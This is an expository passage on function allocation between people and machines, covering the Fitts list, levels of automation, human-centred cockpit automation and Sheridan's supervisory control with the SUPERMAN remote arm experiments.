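# Supervisory control, function allocation and human-centred automation: deciding which tasks machines should do

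## What it means to allocate functions between people and machines

Function allocation means deciding which of a system's functions go to people, which go to machines and which go to both. The decision arises wherever people work with automatic equipment, including in cockpits, control rooms, factories and cars. Human factors researchers, who study how people perform with the equipment they use, approach it through the frameworks of function allocation, supervisory control and human-centred automation.

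### One approach, four ways to fly it

An airliner descending through cloud follows two radio beams sent from the ground, which together form the instrument landing system. The localizer marks the line of the runway, and the glide slope marks the path of descent. Pilots or machines must sense the aircraft's position, compare it with the planned path, choose a correction, move the controls and watch for faults. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA study of airliner cockpits, describes equipment that allows this work to be divided between pilots and machines in at least four ways.

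| Function | By eye in clear weather | Instrument needles | Flight director | Autopilot and autothrottle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sense position | pilot | machine | machine | machine |
| Compare with the plan | pilot | machine | machine | machine |
| Choose a correction | pilot | pilot | machine | machine |
| Move the controls | pilot | pilot | pilot | machine |
| Watch for faults | pilot | pilot | pilot | pilot, with warning devices |

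The needles show how far the aircraft has strayed from each beam, and the pilot works out how to correct it. A flight director computes and displays the necessary pitch and roll, so the pilot only has to follow them by hand. An autopilot uses the same radio signals to fly the path itself, while an autothrottle sets the engine power.

The table simplifies real flying, where pilots mix the columns, for instance by working the throttles themselves while the autopilot steers. Billings also distinguishes between automation that waits for the pilot's consent before starting the next phase of a flight and automation that goes ahead unless the pilot objects. The same hardware could work either way.

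The pilot appears in the bottom row of every column, but the pilot's work differs between columns. A pilot using needles watches for a bad reading, while one using a flight director also has to notice when the computer is solving the wrong problem. A Delta Air Lines DC-9 hit a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in very poor visibility. In Billings's account, the crew had probably followed a flight director in the wrong mode without adequately checking it against the beams.

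### The basic terms

A function is something a system must do, such as detect a fault, described without saying who or what does it. A task is a piece of work within a function that a particular person or machine carries out. In Billings's breakdown of flying, the mission of moving passengers and cargo between two points requires functions such as control of the flight path, and each function divides into tasks. De Winter and Dodou (2011), however, treat "functions", "tasks" and "jobs" as near-synonyms in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

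*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) defines automation narrowly, as a machine carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. Taken literally, this definition excludes the computers that keep some military aircraft stable, because no human pilot could ever do that job unaided. The engineer Thomas Sheridan uses a broader definition in *Automation*, which includes everything machines do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could do it directly. The broad definition suits the landing example better, because much of the equipment in a modern cockpit does work that people never did.

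An allocation can change during a flight. In traded control, person and machine take turns fully controlling a task. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives an example in which pilots have set up an automatic landing when strong winds force the air traffic controller to send them to the opposite end of the runway. That end has no equipment for automatic landing, so the pilots switch off the autopilot and fly the approach themselves, over mountains and under time pressure.

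In shared control, a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time. For example, a lane-keeping system may add a gentle torque to the steering wheel while the driver steers. Researchers disagree about what else the term covers. Inagaki applies it to a driver who steers while a computer holds the speed. De Winter and colleagues consider each control separately, so they would say that this driver steers manually and trades control of the speed. They also exclude systems that only advise, which would rule out the flight director, since the pilot alone moves the controls. Their stricter definition seems more helpful because it limits the term to cases where two agents act on one control and can oppose each other's inputs.

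Authority is the power to decide or act, and responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority so that the pilot can meet an equally broad responsibility for safety. Some equipment limits that authority. On some propeller aircraft, an autofeathering system senses a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow to cut drag. Once the pilots have armed it, it acts without notifying them first. Billings points out that such a device removes part of the pilot's authority without reducing the pilot's responsibility.

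### Automate what you can and leave people the rest

The simplest way to allocate functions is to automate everything the technology allows and give people the rest. Inagaki, who takes his classification from the engineer William Rouse, calls this leftover allocation. The airlines' trade body, quoted by Billings, said that through the 1970s and early 1980s the industry considered it appropriate to automate as much as possible, expecting this to reduce pilots' work and improve safety.

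There was a reasonable case for automating the flight deck. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA paper that is otherwise sceptical, cites an analysis in which a 3% fuel saving could raise one major US carrier's profits by 23%. Human error accounted for more than half of aircraft accidents. Crashes into terrain fell dramatically after Congress required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft is dangerously close to the ground or sinking too fast. Billings, writing after ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners, found that accident rates in US air transport were level or falling.

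The rule causes trouble when a designer applies it to the landing. Equipment can sense the position, compare it with the plan, choose the correction and move the controls. The pilot is left to watch for faults and take over when one appears, a job that nobody chose because a person would be good at it. Wiener and Curry relay a report from a cockpit newsletter about an approach under autopilot in which the glide slope beam had a bend 500 feet above the ground. The autopilot followed the bend and pitched the aircraft steeply down. The pilot was fully aware of what was happening but did not react until a very low pull-up was the only option left. Wiener and Curry caution that such reports are too short to apportion blame between the hardware, the way the crew set it up and what the crew expected of it. Still, a late takeover by a pilot who understood the problem casts some doubt on any scheme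 that relies on the pilot as a backup.

Three terms help in judging a leftover job of this kind:

- **Workload** is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and effort. Billings reports observations that automation may reduce it in cruise, when it is already low, and increase it during climb and descent near airports, when it is already high.
- **Situation awareness** is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The pilot on the bent glide slope apparently had it, so awareness alone does not guarantee a timely response.
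- **Complacency** is checking a machine less than its actual error rate warrants. Billings suspects something like it in two take-off accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, where the crews apparently skipped a check of the aircraft's configuration and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission failed as well.

Inagaki's own objections to leftover allocation are more basic. It takes no account of what people are like, can leave operators unsure whether they or the automation are responsible for a function, and does not ensure that anyone would want the resulting job. He makes the same complaint about economic allocation, in which a function stays with a person only when the person is cheaper than the machine.

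Wiener and Curry wanted designers to ask whether they should automate a function rather than whether they could. Even Douglas, which automated most of the work of reconfiguring its MD-11 airliner's systems after a failure, set a limit that technical feasibility cannot explain. It did not fully automate any action that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

### Three questions in place of one

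The frameworks grew up over about half a century, and each put a different question in the place of "can a machine do it?"

De Winter and Dodou date function allocation research from a 1951 report on the future of air navigation and air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report's famous list sets out which functions people performed better than machines at the time, and which machines performed better.

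In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, monitors it and intervenes, while the computer runs a process directly. The idea dates from 1967 and came from research on remote manipulators, mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. If the arm is on the moon, the signal delay makes direct control slow and laborious, so it works better to give goals to a computer at the far end and let it handle the movements. *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1969) brought the subject to an artificial intelligence conference. According to Sheridan, the work that remains for the person includes planning, programming the computer, monitoring it and intervening.

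Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest level, it acts without regard to the person. The scale made it possible to describe arrangements between full control by a pilot and full control by an autopilot, which a plain comparison of people and machines tends to omit.

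Billings developed his 1991 version of human-centred automation in response to a complaint from the airlines' trade association that no scientifically based philosophy existed for deciding which tasks should go to the machine and which to the pilot. The association made the complaint in a national plan for improving safety through human factors work, which listed automation first. Billings began from the pilot's responsibility for the flight and asked who must stay in command. His principles set out what a pilot needs to be in command in practice as well as on paper. A fully autonomous aircraft cannot be human-centred by his definition, however safe it is, because the human has no critical role in it.

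In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed the stages model to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They split the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and a designer can choose a separate level of automation for each. The first four rows of the landing table correspond closely to these stages. The fifth row, watching for faults, does not, partly because much of that work arises only when a machine does the other four. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

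These approaches came from overlapping groups of researchers, not rival schools. Sheridan helped to write the 1978 and 2000 works, and Billings thanks him for help with the 1991 one. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, a set of short histories by researchers who took part, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) present the sequence as a continuous development from fixing the allocation once, at the design stage, towards adjusting it while the system runs.

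### One function, three answers

The answers to these questions can nonetheless favour different allocations of a single function, such as the decision to abandon a landing when the approach becomes unsafe. Wiener and Curry describe an airliner whose captain continued to land despite three ground proximity warnings. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway at 184 knots, 61 knots above the proper speed, touched down about halfway along and ran off the far end. One person was seriously injured.

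A designer who asks whether the pilot or the machine does the task better has some reason to favour the machine, since the device detected the bad approach while the captain, according to the accident investigators, was completely unaware of his speed. But pilots complained about frequent false alarms from the same kind of device, and an automatic climb in response to a false alarm could itself be dangerous. One accident cannot settle the comparison, which requires error rates for both pilots and devices.

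Asking what work would remain for the pilot leads to a different answer. If the machine broke off landings automatically, the pilot would have to know when it was about to act, recognise a mistaken climb and take back control close to the ground. The bent glide slope is a reason to doubt that pilots would reliably do this in time. A designer with that doubt might leave the manoeuvre to the pilot and work on a better warning instead.

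A designer who starts from who is in command is closer to an answer before considering any of this evidence. On this view, the pilot is responsible for the flight, so the pilot decides and the machine advises. Airliners worked this way when Billings wrote. The warning system alerted the crew but did not manoeuvre the aircraft.

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. When there is almost no time to act, they say, it may be unwise to blame a person for an accident merely because that person held all the authority. Their example is a distracted driver who fails to brake when the car in front slows sharply. A warning helps only if the driver heeds it, whereas automatic braking does not depend on the driver. But if the computer wrongly detects danger, braking hard may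 cause a rear-end collision, while a mistaken warning mostly reduces the driver's trust. In their account, the choice between the two depends on how often the computer is wrong, how often drivers ignore warnings, and how much harm each error does.

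## Comparing what people and machines do well: the Fitts list

In 1950, ten psychologists began planning research for the Air Navigation Development Board on the future American air traffic control system. To decide what to study about controllers, they first had to guess what controllers would still be doing, so they compared people with the machines of the day, although figures on how often either made mistakes were scarce. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Chapanis and colleagues, 1951) summed up the comparison in eleven statements, which later researchers called the Fitts list.

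### The eleven statements and the rule

| People appeared to be better at | Machines appeared to be better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
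| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some statements rested on measurements. In one set of flight experiments, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. The authors admitted that other statements were little better than informed opinion.

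Fitts and colleagues used "perceiving patterns" to describe abilities such as recognising your own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust. Inductive reasoning meant forming new principles from masses of data, as scientists do, while deductive reasoning meant working out what follows from rules already built into the machine. Judgement meant drawing on past experiences that are similar but not identical to the present situation.

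The statements compare people and machines but do not allocate functions between them. De Winter and Dodou state the rule that a literal reading implies, which is to automate the functions that machines perform better and give the others to people. This rule is stricter than leftover allocation because a machine must outperform a person to be given a function.

### Applying the rule to a controller's work

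One function in air traffic control is to make sure that no two aircraft receive the same block of airspace. With 20 aircraft in the area, there are 190 pairs to compare, and the comparisons go out of date as the aircraft move. The work is repetitive, follows a fixed rule, involves many comparisons at once, and requires completely replacing old positions with new ones. These features match four of the five statements in the machine column, so the function goes to the machine.

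Another function is handling an emergency that nobody has planned for, such as an aircraft that loses its radio and most of its instruments in cloud near a busy airport. An experienced controller may never have met this exact problem but can draw on similar cases, including some they have only heard about. A person is better suited to this function than a machine because people are better at the kind of memory, improvisation and judgement it requires.

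Each allocation looks sensible separately, but the functions depend on each other. To clear a path for the stricken aircraft, a controller must know where the other aircraft are and where they are heading. Controllers learn this by keeping the aircraft apart, so one who has left that work to a machine for the past hour may not know it. Fitts and colleagues recognised this difficulty, writing that nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time beforehand. The rule considers one function at a time, so a designer who follows it literally has no reason to ask how performing one function helps a person perform another.

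### What the authors actually claimed

The authors attached a warning to the list, that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build in the future. Both columns refer to "present-day machines". They also did not treat the choice as one between a person and a machine for each item. They described four roles that people might have in a future system:

- Machines do everything, and people only build and maintain them.
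- Machines do the work while people monitor them and take over in an emergency.
- Semi-automatic machines do most of the work, but people routinely carry out certain critical functions.
- People do most of the critical work, with better displays, computers and communication links than they had in 1951.

Fitts and his colleagues were sceptical of having people monitor automatic machines, because they thought people were poor monitors and that monitoring was one of the worst tasks for keeping anyone alert. They proposed instead that machines should monitor people and stop them from breaking basic safety rules. The ground proximity warning system, which was later introduced on airliners, partly does this. The psychologist Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee overseeing the work, wrote in his foreword that not everyone would agree that people were such bad monitors. Fitts and his colleagues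 listed the claim as a hypothesis to test, for example in power plants and military lookout posts.

Fitts and colleagues made two further recommendations that do not follow from the list. They wanted human tasks to provide activity and to be intrinsically interesting, because active people stay alert, keep up with events and maintain their skills. They feared that a pilot who relied too much on an autopilot would lose some skill in flying by hand. Equipment could also affect how people learned the job. Most control centres had new boards for tracking the progress of flights, arranged so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistants therefore learned little on the job, and Fitts and colleagues thought the government might soon have to open special schools.

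These recommendations can conflict with the rule. A machine may be slightly better at a task that keeps a controller alert, and a designer cannot tell from the list whether the machine's advantage or the controller's alertness matters more. Fitts and his colleagues also left out cost, although they supposed that any fixed budget probably had one best combination of people and equipment.

In 1962 Fitts wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make such a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" (quoted by de Winter and Dodou). This seems fair to the eleven statements when they are read without the surrounding chapter, as many later readers read them. But it is rather harsh on the chapter, whose warnings about monitoring and loss of skill have held up better than the list.

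### Are people and machines comparable at all?

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in every existing version of the list were correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that the two complement each other, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. He also thought the comparison would put people at a disadvantage, because the more closely a person resembles a machine, the easier it is to replace that person with one. A designer who describes people in machine terms, he thought, will tend to design them out of the system.

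The example of the stricken aircraft supports Jordan up to a point, because ranking the separate abilities of the controller and the equipment does not capture how they work together. But a designer who knows only that the two are complementary still cannot decide which of them should keep the other aircraft apart in the meantime. De Winter and Dodou make this criticism of all theories that start from complementarity. They also point out that Jordan's contrast between flexible people and consistent machines is a shorter form of the Fitts list. It is hard to see how anyone could combine people and machines well without first comparing what each can do. Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected allocation by such lists altogether, arguing that automation transforms the work people do.

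The psychologist James Reason sharpened the worry about replacement in 1987. He argued that a machine should do any task a designer can describe exactly, and that the tasks nobody can describe exactly go to a person, whose flexibility is equally hard to define. Comparing people with machines is then unnecessary, because whether the task can be described exactly already decides who does it. Fitts had noticed the same problem in 1962. He reasoned that once psychologists understood how a person performed some function, they would have a mathematical model of it, which engineers could presumably use to build a machine that did it as well or better. Failure to build such a machine would show only that psychologists did not yet understand the function.

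De Winter and Dodou reply that the list openly credits people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as induction. This was true in 1951, but it is a weak defence because it makes the human column a list of what psychologists had not yet explained.

A better reply is that a comparison does not require a description of how either party does the job. An air traffic authority could give the same hundred recorded near-collisions to a group of controllers and to a computer program, then count the misses and false alarms, without knowing how either reached its answers. Automation does not require a description either. Engineers can train a program on examples to recognise faces, even though nobody has written down exactly how to recognise one. So the paradox does not show that comparison is pointless, though it does suggest that the human column will shrink. Machine learning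 has made this more likely, because engineers no longer have to wait for a psychological theory of each ability before automating it.

### Cost, values and functions without a clear winner

Alphonse Chapanis co-wrote the 1951 report with nine others, but by 1965 he was among the critics. De Winter and Dodou cite him with others who complained that such lists leave out economic cost, social values and rapid technological change.

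The objection about cost is correct, and Fitts and his colleagues had already conceded it in 1951. Suppose a machine catches slightly more conflicts between aircraft than a controller does, but costs as much as ten controllers. Going by the list, an airport should choose the machine, but with a fixed budget it might do better to hire more people. The answer could also differ between two countries with different wages, even if the machine and the controllers performed identically in both.

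Values are harder to deal with because better measurement does not remove the problem. People may want a human to make certain decisions even if a machine would make them more accurately, perhaps because they want someone to be accountable for the result. Comparing human and machine abilities can help them estimate how much accuracy they would lose, but not decide whether to accept that loss.

Changing technology can make the Fitts list out of date, but designers can still follow the rule of giving each function to whichever performs it better, provided that somebody keeps the comparison current. This is awkward in practice because airliners and control centres stay in service for decades, and an allocation that was right when they were designed can become wrong as technology changes.

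Other critics noticed that the rule assumes either the person or the machine is clearly better at each task. When both do a task well, a small difference in performance is a poor reason for choosing between them. It would make more sense to assign tasks so that the human controller stays busy and in practice, or to let the work pass between person and machine as circumstances change.

Sometimes neither people nor machines can do a task well. The 1951 report contains an example, although Fitts and colleagues did not present it as one. Flight times were so uncertain that even perfectly scheduled take-offs could not guarantee landings one or two minutes apart. During the Berlin airlift, pilots took off three or four minutes apart and could not hold that spacing along the air corridors. Fitts and colleagues concluded that the greatest gains would come from better control in the area around the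 airport, where controllers could still adjust the order and spacing of arrivals. They changed what the system had to do at each point instead of asking whether a person or a machine was less bad at predicting flight times. The list alone would have given a designer no reason to consider such a change.

### A theory of what gets automated

The list has remained in use despite these objections. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, cited by de Winter and Dodou, found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for function allocation. No clearly better method replaced it. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, judged that designers had made little progress on function allocation in more than 60 years.

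De Winter and Dodou argue that the list has lasted because it is a good scientific theory. They assess it by criteria that cognitive scientists apply to models, including plausible assumptions, simplicity, agreement with observed data and application to new cases. They interpret the list as a theory that performance is the main force behind automation, so functions go to machines once machines outperform people. They say this fits existing systems, in which machines mostly collect data and run automatic controls while operators diagnose problems, plan and decide.

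De Winter and Dodou also think that rivals to the Fitts list give up too much to gain detail. One newer model calculates how long an in-car system should wait between messages to the driver, based on the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. They doubt that its calculations would be valid outside the laboratory. The model also applies only to a narrow problem, whereas the Fitts list, though crude, covers aircraft, robots and cars.

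This is a reasonable defence of the list as a rough description, but it is less convincing as evidence for the theory, because leftover allocation would produce much the same pattern. If designers automated everything they could, machines would also run the controls while people did the diagnosis. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to check whether people or machines were given the functions that machines could perform, but less well than people. De Winter and Dodou's general examples do not separate out these functions.

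De Winter and Dodou offer the theory as an explanation of allocations that designers have already made, not as a method for making new ones. They accept that it ignores job satisfaction, learning, safety, cost and the connections between functions, since any simple theory has to ignore something. Even if the theory is right, one of these omissions may decide a designer's choice. Knowing that separation checks usually go to machines is useful, but the designer of a control room still has to ensure that the controller can manage an emergency afterwards.

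### Which statements still hold?

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 people from 103 countries, reached through a crowdsourcing service, to vote on each of the list's eleven statements. The respondents considered machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all listed as human strengths in 1951. De Winter and Hancock reported no such reversal for improvisation, induction or judgement.

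The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it measured beliefs rather than performance. Some of the disagreement was also smaller than it looked, because whether people or machines are better at detection depends on the signal. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues praised the human eye for detecting the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, but they also noted that machines could respond to wavelengths that people cannot see or hear.

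Machines had already begun to catch up with people in perception before the survey. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou listed face recognition and lip-reading among the activities in which computers surpassed people under certain circumstances. These activities are closer to the 1951 report's idea of perceiving patterns than a simple test of sensitivity would be, because faces and lips, like the dusty car, look different as the light and angle change. The general claim that people are better at perceiving patterns looks out of date, but a designer still has to find out whether computers do better in the circumstances of a particular control room.

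De Winter and Dodou nevertheless expected people to keep charge of the bigger picture, through pattern perception, induction and improvisation. The case for induction is now much weaker. ARC-AGI-2 tests it with puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker studies a few examples in which one grid turns into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. An independent result would be stronger evidence than a developer's own, but a lead of 35 percentage points is large enough that nobody should still treat induction in general as a human speciality.

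However, the 1951 report's example of induction was more ambitious. It was the original idea behind Einstein's theory, which involved finding a new principle in a mass of observations. In a grid puzzle, somebody has already chosen the rule and picked examples that reveal it. The score is therefore direct evidence of the ability to infer a rule from a few clean examples, but only indirect evidence of the kind of induction in the list. It is even weaker evidence about perception, because nothing obscures the coloured grids.

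The puzzles provide even weaker evidence about judgement. Each puzzle resembles earlier ones without matching them, which is part of what "judgement" meant in the 1951 list, but each also has a correct answer. An air traffic controller with one aircraft in distress and a queue of others short of fuel may have several defensible options and no way to learn afterwards whether a different one would have been better. A high score on the puzzles gives some reason to doubt that people will remain better at judgement, but it does not show that machines are now better at it.

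The machine column also needs checking, because "machine" now covers more than it did in 1951. Then it meant a device that followed built-in rules, and such devices are still faster and more uniform than people at routine work. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a designer who chooses one for its skill at induction cannot assume that it also has the consistency the list attributes to machines.

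### From a score to a job

Fitts and colleagues insisted that a fair comparison required knowing what standard of performance to expect from people in a given task, how much individuals would vary and how long they would need to train. An average of 60% among puzzle-solvers does not establish any of these for air traffic controllers, whose employers select and train them for different work.

They also wanted researchers to test systems until they broke down, because the better system under a light load may be the worse one under a heavy load. For example, automatic telephone exchanges had failed completely when disasters overloaded them, whereas informed people believed that human operators would have got at least some calls through. The authors regarded this as only a hypothesis. Still, the average score on a set of separate puzzles cannot show whether a system slows down, drops some of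 its work or stops altogether when too many problems arrive at once.

The puzzles also leave out much of the controller's job. They do not change while someone is solving them, they include all the necessary information, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A controller has to notice that there is a problem, get missing facts from a pilot who may be mistaken, and act while the aircraft are moving. Even on the puzzles, 95% accuracy means one wrong answer in twenty. Whether a control room could tolerate that rate would depend on how much harm the errors did and whether anyone could recognise them in time to correct them.

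## Supervisory control: directing a machine that does the work

Recognising a machine's errors and correcting them in time is a job in itself. Supervisory control describes this job, which the Fitts list omits. The reasoning behind supervisory control starts with the mechanical arm on the moon.

### Moving and waiting

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, so an operator on Earth sees the result of a movement about 2.6 seconds after commanding it. Suppose the operator lowers the arm's hand towards a rock and orders it to stop when the picture shows the two touching. By the time the order arrives, the hand has been pushing against the rock for 2.6 seconds.

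Operators can avoid this by making a small movement, waiting for the picture to catch up and then moving again. But if a task needs 20 of these movements, the operator waits 52 seconds in total, and delicate work needs more movements. Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, cite experiments by William Ferrell and others in which a delay could make tasks take four or more times as long.

Brooks and Sheridan considered a similar problem under water. A long cable is heavy and drags on a vehicle, but a vehicle without one must communicate by sound, which travels about 1,600 metres a second. At a depth of 1,600 metres, each command therefore arrives about a second late, and the picture takes another second to start coming back. A sound link also carries so little information that even a coarse television picture would need a second or two more to arrive in full.

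### Two control loops

In *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer beside a remote arm. The computer would be "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base". They modelled this on how a human supervisor directs a subordinate.

Their idea depends on splitting one control loop into two. A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a goal and correcting the difference. When a person moves the arm directly, the person closes the only loop, and every correction has to cross the gap between Earth and moon. In supervisory control, the fast corrections stay at the far end, in an inner loop:

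1. Sensors measure the positions of the arm's joints and the forces on them.
2. The remote computer compares the measurements with its current goal, such as closing the hand on a nut.
3. It calculates a correction and drives the motors.
4. The sensors measure again, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

The person works in a slower, outer loop:

1. The person studies the situation and chooses a goal.
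2. A computer on the person's side turns the goal into a short coded instruction and transmits it.
3. The remote computer pursues the goal through the inner loop.
4. It sends back only the information that the person needs in order to supervise.
5. The person lets the work continue, changes the goal or takes over.

The delay now occurs once per goal instead of once per movement. An operator who replaces 20 movements with three goals waits about 8 seconds instead of 52.

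Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, calls the computer that deals with the person the human-interactive computer and the one that deals with the work the task-interactive computer. One human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones. Each task-interactive computer then has to wait its turn for the person's attention, which creates a gap between it and the human-interactive computer even if they are in the same room. This is why the model came to cover more than work at a distance. Sheridan (1976), in *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control*, had already applied it to aircraft, nuclear power stations, chemical plants and industrial robots.

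Supervisory control has a strict definition and a looser one. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported on a workshop of nine experts, who generally used the term for a computer that closes a control loop through its own sensors and motors. The experts also allowed a broader form, in which a computer processes data for display and turns a person's commands into detailed actions. The autopilot in the landing example meets the strict definition, but the flight director does not, because the pilot still closes the loop by hand.

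### Five roles for the person

Sheridan's 1984 report lists six things the supervisor does: plan, teach, monitor, discover when the machine has failed or finished, intervene and learn. Discovering a failure or a finished task is mostly monitoring, so the six can be treated as five roles.

| Role | What goes in | What the person does | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The aim, the state of the site and the machine's limits | Chooses goals, their order and which of them to hand over | A sequence of goals |
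| Teach | The plan and the commands that the machine accepts | Turns the plan into instructions, by typing, pressing buttons or demonstrating | A program |
| Monitor | Pictures, readings and alarms | Compares events with the plan and looks for failure or completion | A judgement that the work is on course, finished or going wrong |
| Intervene | That judgement and the machine's present state | Stops the machine, takes manual control or reprograms it | A safe stop, a manual repair or a new program |
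| Learn | Experience of earlier runs | Works out what to do differently | Better plans and programs |

The supervisor's roles affect one another. After intervening, the supervisor often has to teach the machine something new before restarting it, and what the supervisor learns from one job changes the plan for the next.

The list has varied over the years. Brooks and Sheridan describe the original comparison with a human boss, in which the last item was trusting subordinates to carry out their instructions. In *Automation*, Sheridan again lists six functions, but one is diagnosing problems, which he separates from monitoring and intervening. The separation is useful. If an arm stops halfway through unscrewing a nut, the nut may have jammed or the hand may have slipped, and an operator who responds to the wrong cause could break something.

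Monitoring also requires an accurate view of what is going on, not just a confident one. Suppose that four yes-or-no facts describe the arm: whether the hand is closed, whether the nut is free, whether the arm is over the storage box and whether the power is on. They make 16 possible combinations. Sheridan's 1984 report measures knowledge by how far a person has narrowed the possibilities, so a supervisor who is sure of one combination has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of it, even if that combination is wrong. Sheridan therefore needed a second measure, which he called calibration, for how well the belief matches the truth. A display that makes a supervisor more certain can leave calibration unchanged or even worsen it.

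### Predictable work for the machine

In a passage that Brooks and Sheridan quote, Sheridan says that engineers automate what they understand and can predict, and "hope the human supervisor will take care of" the rest. At one extreme, an engineer can specify every step in advance and automate the whole task. At the other, nobody knows what the next step will be, so a person does it all by hand. Supervisory control is for the tasks in between.

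The rule assigns to the person whatever the engineers failed to foresee, so it closely resembles leftover allocation. The word "hope" is accurate, because nothing in the rule ensures that the person will understand an unforeseen event any better than the engineers did.

The rule becomes more useful when designers apply it to parts of a task. Brooks and Sheridan distinguish between absolute tasks, where the arm makes the same joint movements every time, and relative tasks, where the pattern of movement is known but the location is not. Fetching a tool from a rack bolted to the vehicle is absolute. Unscrewing a nut on the seabed is relative, because the turning motion is always the same but the nut's position relative to the vehicle changes each time the vehicle parks. In 1979, they considered computer vision too unreliable and expensive to find the nut, so they had the person place the arm's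 hand on it and the computer do the rest.

For this to work, the computer has to reuse a movement it learned somewhere else. If the arm holds the free end of a 20-centimetre wrench to the left of the nut, an observer sees a quarter-turn anticlockwise move the hand 20 centimetres to the right and 20 down. If the hand starts above the nut, the same quarter-turn moves it 20 centimetres to the left and 20 down. But measured from the hand, facing the nut, both movements go 20 centimetres forwards and 20 to the right.

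The computer therefore stores movements relative to the hand's starting position and orientation. If the matrix T₀ describes the hand's position and orientation at the start of the lesson, and T₁ describes them at a later point, the computer stores D = T₀⁻¹T₁. When the operator places the hand at a new starting position and orientation S₀, the computer moves it to S₀D.

### Teaching an arm to remove a nut

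Brooks and Sheridan built a system called SUPERMAN, short for "supervisory manipulation", to test whether supervisory control was worth the effort. It had a mechanical arm with six independent directions of movement, a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory and a panel of command buttons. To teach it a job, the operator moved the arm into each position, pressed a button to record that position and added commands such as "grasp" or "open".

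The program for removing a nut works like this:

1. Go to the starting position on the nut.
2. Close the hand with a set force.
3. Turn the hand through half a circle.
4. Pull back slightly.
5. If the pull meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on the bolt. Undo the pull, open the hand and go back to step 1.
6. If the resistance is lower, the nut is free. Stop, still holding it.

The computer determines how many turns to make by measuring the force, an example of the "limited decisions" in the 1967 proposal. A separate program drops whatever the hand is holding into a box. The operator can join the two programs and assign them to one button, then place the hand on any nut within reach and press the button.

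The operator can also monitor the arm's progress by watching a pointer on the screen, which moves down the program as the arm executes each line. If a joint meets too much force, the computer sounds a rapid series of beeps, backs the arm away from the obstacle and waits for a decision. The operator can resume the program, jump to another part of it or go back to manual control. A red panic button cuts the power.

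### Taking over

The way an operator takes over from a running program turned out to need its own design. In master/slave manual control, the operator moves a replica of the arm and the real arm copies its position. While a program runs, the computer freezes the replica and moves only the real arm, so the two no longer match when the operator takes over. If the computer simply handed over control, the real arm would jump to the replica's position.

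Brooks and Sheridan say autopilots do not have this problem because a pilot's control stick commands a rate of change, not a position. They considered making the replica follow the arm throughout, but some of the arm's movements were too complicated for the operator's hand to follow. SUPERMAN therefore leaves the mismatch in place at first and gradually removes it while the operator works. Removing it too quickly makes the arm move in ways the operator did not ask for, while removing it too slowly means the operator has to deal with an emergency using an arm that does not quite point where the replica points. The computer starts at a fixed rate, which the operator can increase by holding down a button. The operator cannot leave the takeover state until the mismatch is gone.

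Some version of this choice arises in any system where a person holds a physical control that can drift out of step with the machine. The assurance that "the person can always take over" therefore depends on a process that takes time and can go wrong.

### Was it faster?

Brooks and Sheridan tested SUPERMAN on six tasks that they considered typical of underwater work. Operators watched through one or two television cameras as they fetched a tool, put it back, removed a nut, sorted 13 blocks into two buckets by size, opened or closed a valve, and shovelled plastic beads that stood in for soil.

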